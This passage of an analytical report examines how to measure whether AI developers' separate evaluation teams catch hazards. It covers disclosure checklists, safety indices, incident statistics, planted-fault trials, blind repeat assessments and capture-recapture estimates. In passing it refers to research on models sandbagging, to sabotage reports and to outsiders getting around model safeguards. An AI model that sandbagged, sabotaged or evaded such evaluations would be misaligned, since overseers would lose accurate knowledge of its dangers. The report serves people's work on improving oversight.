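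Part of the gap between developers' reports and outside papers probably comes from how the researchers found their sources, so it is weaker evidence for outside evaluation than it looks. They included a developer's report because the company had released a model, and the report scored zero on every topic it left out. They included an outside paper because it turned up in a search for one of the topics, so it could hardly score zero on that topic. They also excluded outside papers that had not passed peer review.

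Reuel and colleagues say they checked whether developers reported an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was sound. A company that described a bad privacy test in full would score 3, while one that ran an excellent test but didn't report it would score 0. A missing report could also mean either that the company never ran the evaluation or that it withheld the result. In interviews with ten people from organisations that develop models, one said that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product or a regulator requires them. Another said companies leave out environmental effects because they don't want to look bad.

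The study left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons. The nearest equivalent for those is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist of 28 details that a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. Most concern the tests themselves, such as the number of questions and how human experts scored on them. The two that relate more directly to evaluators' freedom are how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about what the results meant.

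Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually judged each item independently as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then settled any disagreements, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object. At least one report fully or partly satisfied 16 of the 23 items in the final comparison. No report satisfied the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and saying what result would have changed the conclusion.

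Missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggested no progress. The company had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. One of those human scores came from a harder version of the test, so the comparison is rough.

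These examples are a good argument for disclosure, because readers who have the details can catch mistakes. But the checklist scores do not count those mistakes. In a full report on Heron, the evaluators would state that they tested the model on forty networks, all with the same control software, for an hour each. The report could earn nearly full marks even if they concluded from this that Heron cannot attack a waterworks.

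### Grades and expert opinion

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July 2026 edition covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

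Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and received a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed or whether adding one more would have changed the result.

One indicator closely related to internal evaluation teams is whether a developer commissions outside experts to check its own tests for dangerous capabilities. The entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned", but each entry covers the evidence on only one model. Anthropic's entry is for Opus 4.7 and doesn't reflect a related kind of check, METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports on two previous models.

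The entries for Elon Musk's company xAI are even harder to interpret. For the previous edition, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned outside safety testing of Grok 4, without naming the testers. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, and the entry on outside testing of Grok 4.1 reads "Not specified in the system card". The company may have stopped using outside testers or just stopped disclosing them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't independently verify what companies tell it.

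*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives percentage scores to published safety policies. OpenAI's policy scores 9% for how it models risk. The paper criticizes OpenAI for choosing which threats to track before working out how each could cause harm, and calls for explicit estimates of how likely and how large each harm would be. Both criticisms seem fair, but a score for a written policy is weak evidence of how often the staff who follow it miss a hazard.

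Support for outside checks dates back to at least 2023. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how much they agreed with 50 statements about what leading developers should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and have third parties audit their models. The 41 who did not reply may have been less enthusiastic. More importantly, the survey is over three years old, and it recorded what experts thought developers should do without testing whether those practices work.

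### Too few accidents to count

A more direct approach would be to count what goes wrong after release. Suppose a developer with a separate evaluation team has released 20 models without a serious incident. If each release has the same chance p of an incident, and the releases are independent of one another, the chance of n clean releases in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to 20 releases.

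| True chance of a serious incident per release | Chance of 20 clean releases |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 14% | 5% |

A clean record over 20 releases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 14%, or one serious incident in every seven releases, which few people would call safe. To rule out a rate above 1%, the developer would need 299 clean releases. At the pace cited by Gomez and colleagues, one major release about every 110 days, that would take 90 years.

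Comparing two groups of releases is harder still. Suppose a separate team halves the rate of serious incidents from 10% to 5%. A study would need about 435 releases with a separate team and 435 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only 20 in each group, researchers would expect one incident in the safer group and two in the other, and there would be a 39% chance that the safer group had at least as many incidents as the other.

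Even 435 is too low, because releases from the same company are not independent. They share staff, test software and habits, so a mistake in one assessment is likely to turn up in the next. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size, which for n releases from one company is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r measures how alike the company's releases are, from 0 for no more alike than releases from different companies to 1 for identical outcomes. If r is only 0.1, 20 releases provide about as much information as 7 independent ones. The study would then need about 1,260 releases in each group, from 63 companies with 20 releases each. The Future of Life Institute found nine companies worth grading.

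Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring a more common problem than serious incidents, such as outsiders getting around a model's safeguards within a month of release. If a separate team cut that rate from 50% to 25%, 58 independent releases in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The result would be useful, but a team that is good at catching common problems may not be any better at catching catastrophic ones.

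### Companies differ in other ways

A very large sample would not remove confounding, in which something else explains both the separate team and the better results. Developers that pay for a separate team may also be richer, more cautious or more closely watched by regulators.

Suppose cautious companies have a serious incident in 5% of their releases and hasty companies in 15%, whether or not they have a separate evaluation team. Suppose also that cautious companies account for 80% of releases with a separate team but only 20% of those without one. The incident rate would then be 7% with a separate team (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%) and 13% without. Separate teams would seem to cut incidents almost in half, even though the difference comes entirely from which companies have them.

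The bias can also go the other way. A company may set up a separate team because its models have become dangerous, so the companies with the strongest teams could have the most incidents. As in the studies of corporate audit, researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured.

Counting the problems that companies report can also mislead, because better evaluators find more of them. If two models each have 20 hazards, and one company's team reports 15 while the other's reports 5, the second model looks safer. A developer that expects readers to make this mistake has a reason not to look hard for hazards. Rating companies on disclosure partly counters that incentive, since the first company would get credit for publishing its findings.

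Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems, but AI developers rarely change one thing at a time. OpenAI reportedly reorganised its Preparedness team in the same summer that it tightened security after the attack on Hugging Face and prepared to release a much more capable model. If its assessments got better or worse afterwards, any of these could be the cause. Companies also tend to reform after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably be better even without the reform.

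### Planting faults on purpose

A developer can measure its miss rate much faster by creating faults for its staff to find. Researchers have done this with whole models, but the auditing game on sandbagging used only five models in its main round because each took so much work to prepare and examine. Planting errors in the evidence that reviewers read would take far less work. In Heron's case, a referee could change "one hour per network" to "one day per network" in the report's summary, leave the original test logs alone, and see whether any reviewer checked the summary against the logs.

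The referee would need to keep a sealed list of the planted faults and remove them before anyone used the report to make a decision. Some reports should contain no planted faults, so that the referee can also count false alarms. These reports may still contain real mistakes, so someone would have to check each warning before counting it as a false alarm.

Small trials would give imprecise estimates of how many faults reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 8 of 10 faults, the best estimate of their miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. If they catch 80 of 100, the interval narrows to between 13% and 29%. Distinguishing a team that misses 40% of faults from one that misses 20% would take about 82 faults per team. That is a lot of sabotaged models, but a company could get through that many altered reports in months instead of decades.

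The result depends heavily on which faults the referee chooses. METR made this point about Anthropic's blind audits, whose faults it thought were too easy to find. One solution is to copy real mistakes. For example, a referee could give reviewers a staff survey in which nobody thinks a model can replace a researcher, and put the respondents' first, less reassuring answers in an appendix.

Nobody can plant a fault they have not thought of. If the referee also assumed that forty networks with one manufacturer's software were a broad test, the trial would never include that mistake. A record of surprises from earlier models would help, but a low miss rate on planted faults would still apply only to the kinds of fault that someone had imagined.

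Reviewers may also work harder when they know a trial is under way. A developer could reduce this effect by planting faults at random throughout the year, so that reviewers treat every report as a possible test. This would also encourage them to check reports properly.

### Assessing the same model twice

In a blind repeat assessment, a second team assesses the same model without seeing the first team's results. This tests repeatability without requiring planted faults. The repeat pollution readings in Gujarat were a similar check.

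The percentage of cases on which two teams agree can be misleading when most models pass. Suppose two teams judge the same 50 cases, deciding in each whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Both say no in 44 cases and yes in 2. In the other 4 they disagree, with each team saying yes in 2. They agree in 92% of all cases, but in only two of the six where at least one team raised a warning.

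Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each team says yes in 4 of 50 cases, or 8%. If they chose those cases at random, they would agree about 85% of the time (0.08² + 0.92²). They actually agree 92% of the time, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

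The first team should also repeat some of its own tests. A model's answers vary between runs, so Heron might break into two networks in one run and five in the next, even when the same team runs both tests. A developer that doesn't know how large this variation is could mistake it for a difference between teams.

Disagreements between teams are probably the most useful result, because they can be investigated. If a second team gave Heron a full day and broke into twenty-five networks, the company would learn that the first team had not allowed enough time. Agreement is less informative, because two teams can also agree when both have missed the same problem.

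### Keeping a log of findings and decisions

To measure uptake, a developer needs to record what happens to each finding. An entry could give the date, the evidence, how serious the evaluator thought the finding was, who heard about it and what they decided. Gomez and colleagues list incident records and internal test outputs among the material an internal auditor could examine, so much of this information may already exist but be scattered.

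Suppose a log contains 40 serious findings from one year. Thirty reached the executive who decided on release, and 18 of those led to a change, so uptake was 45%. The log also shows that 10 findings never reached the executive and that the executive decided not to act on 12. A separate reporting line might help with the findings that never reached the executive, but it would help with the other 12 only if it led to someone else making the decision.

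Some findings are false alarms, so an uptake of 100% would not be ideal. The log should include the reason for each decision and what the company learned later. It should also record tests that managers cancelled or evaluators did not have time to run, because the findings won't include hazards that nobody tested for.

Staff could also record predictions in the same log. Before each release, evaluators might estimate the chance that outsiders will get round a particular safeguard within 30 days. If they give a 10% chance on 50 occasions and it happens 5 times, their estimates are about right. If it happens 20 times, they are far too confident in the safeguards. This would give evaluators regular feedback, much as banks get from back-testing, though only for events common enough to count. Outsiders would benefit too if companies published the predictions, and the STREAM checklist already includes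 an item for developers' predictions of how well models will do on its tests in the near future.

Keeping a log can change what evaluators record. An evaluator who knows that a court might read the log may raise an awkward concern by phone instead. One who expects managers to count entries may fill the log with trivial ones. An internal auditor could check for both problems by interviewing a random sample of staff and comparing their accounts with the log.

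### Comparing two lists of problems

Evaluators can estimate how many problems two teams both missed by comparing the teams' separate lists. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose an internal team finds 20 real problems in a model, outsiders find 15, and 10 are on both lists. The outsiders found 10 of the internal team's 20 problems, or half. If they also found half of all the problems, there must be about 30. In general,

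estimated total = internal list × outside list ÷ problems on both lists

which here is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The internal team found about two thirds of the total. The two teams together found 25, so about five problems remain undiscovered.

Because these numbers are small, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 42, even if every assumption holds, so the internal team's share could be as high as 77% or as low as 48%.

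The calculation assumes that a problem found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Shared blind spots break this assumption. If the model had another 20 problems that neither team could have found because both used the same kind of test, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 30. But the real total would be 50, and the internal team would have found 40% of the problems instead of 67%. The estimate will also be too low if some problems are more obvious than others, because both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap.

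The overlap also depends on what each team knows about the other's work, as the table shows. In every row, the internal team's list has 20 problems.

| How the outsiders' list was made | Outside list | On both lists | Estimated total | Internal team's estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They worked without seeing the internal list | 15 | 10 | 30 | 67% |
| They saw a draft and added 5 problems from it | 20 | 15 | 27 | 75% |
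| They saw a draft and included everything in it | 25 | 20 | 25 | 80% |
| They saw a draft and mostly looked elsewhere | 15 | 5 | 60 | 33% |

In the second and third rows, the internal team appears to have done better, although its work has not changed. Outsiders who read a draft and agree with it make it look more complete than it is. In the last row, the internal team looks far worse because outsiders sensibly avoid repeating its work. METR's published reviews of Anthropic can't be used for this calculation because METR had seen the internal team's draft, and because it published its main objections rather than every problem it found.

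A referee also has to decide when two findings are the same. One team might write that Heron had too little time, and another that the testers did not draw out its full ability. If the referee in the original example counts 8 matches instead of 10, the estimated total rises to about 38 and the internal team's share falls to 53%. The referee should set the matching rules in advance and remove false alarms from both lists. Comparing severe problems separately would also make sense, since an internal team could find two thirds of all problems and miss the only one that could kill people.

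More outsiders may soon be able to give developers a second list of hazards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An Illinois law, SB 315, will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Illinois audits will check whether a company has met its obligations under the law, so auditors could complete them without listing any hazards. A developer that wanted to estimate its miss rate could ask its auditors to test the model and submit their own list before seeing the internal assessment.
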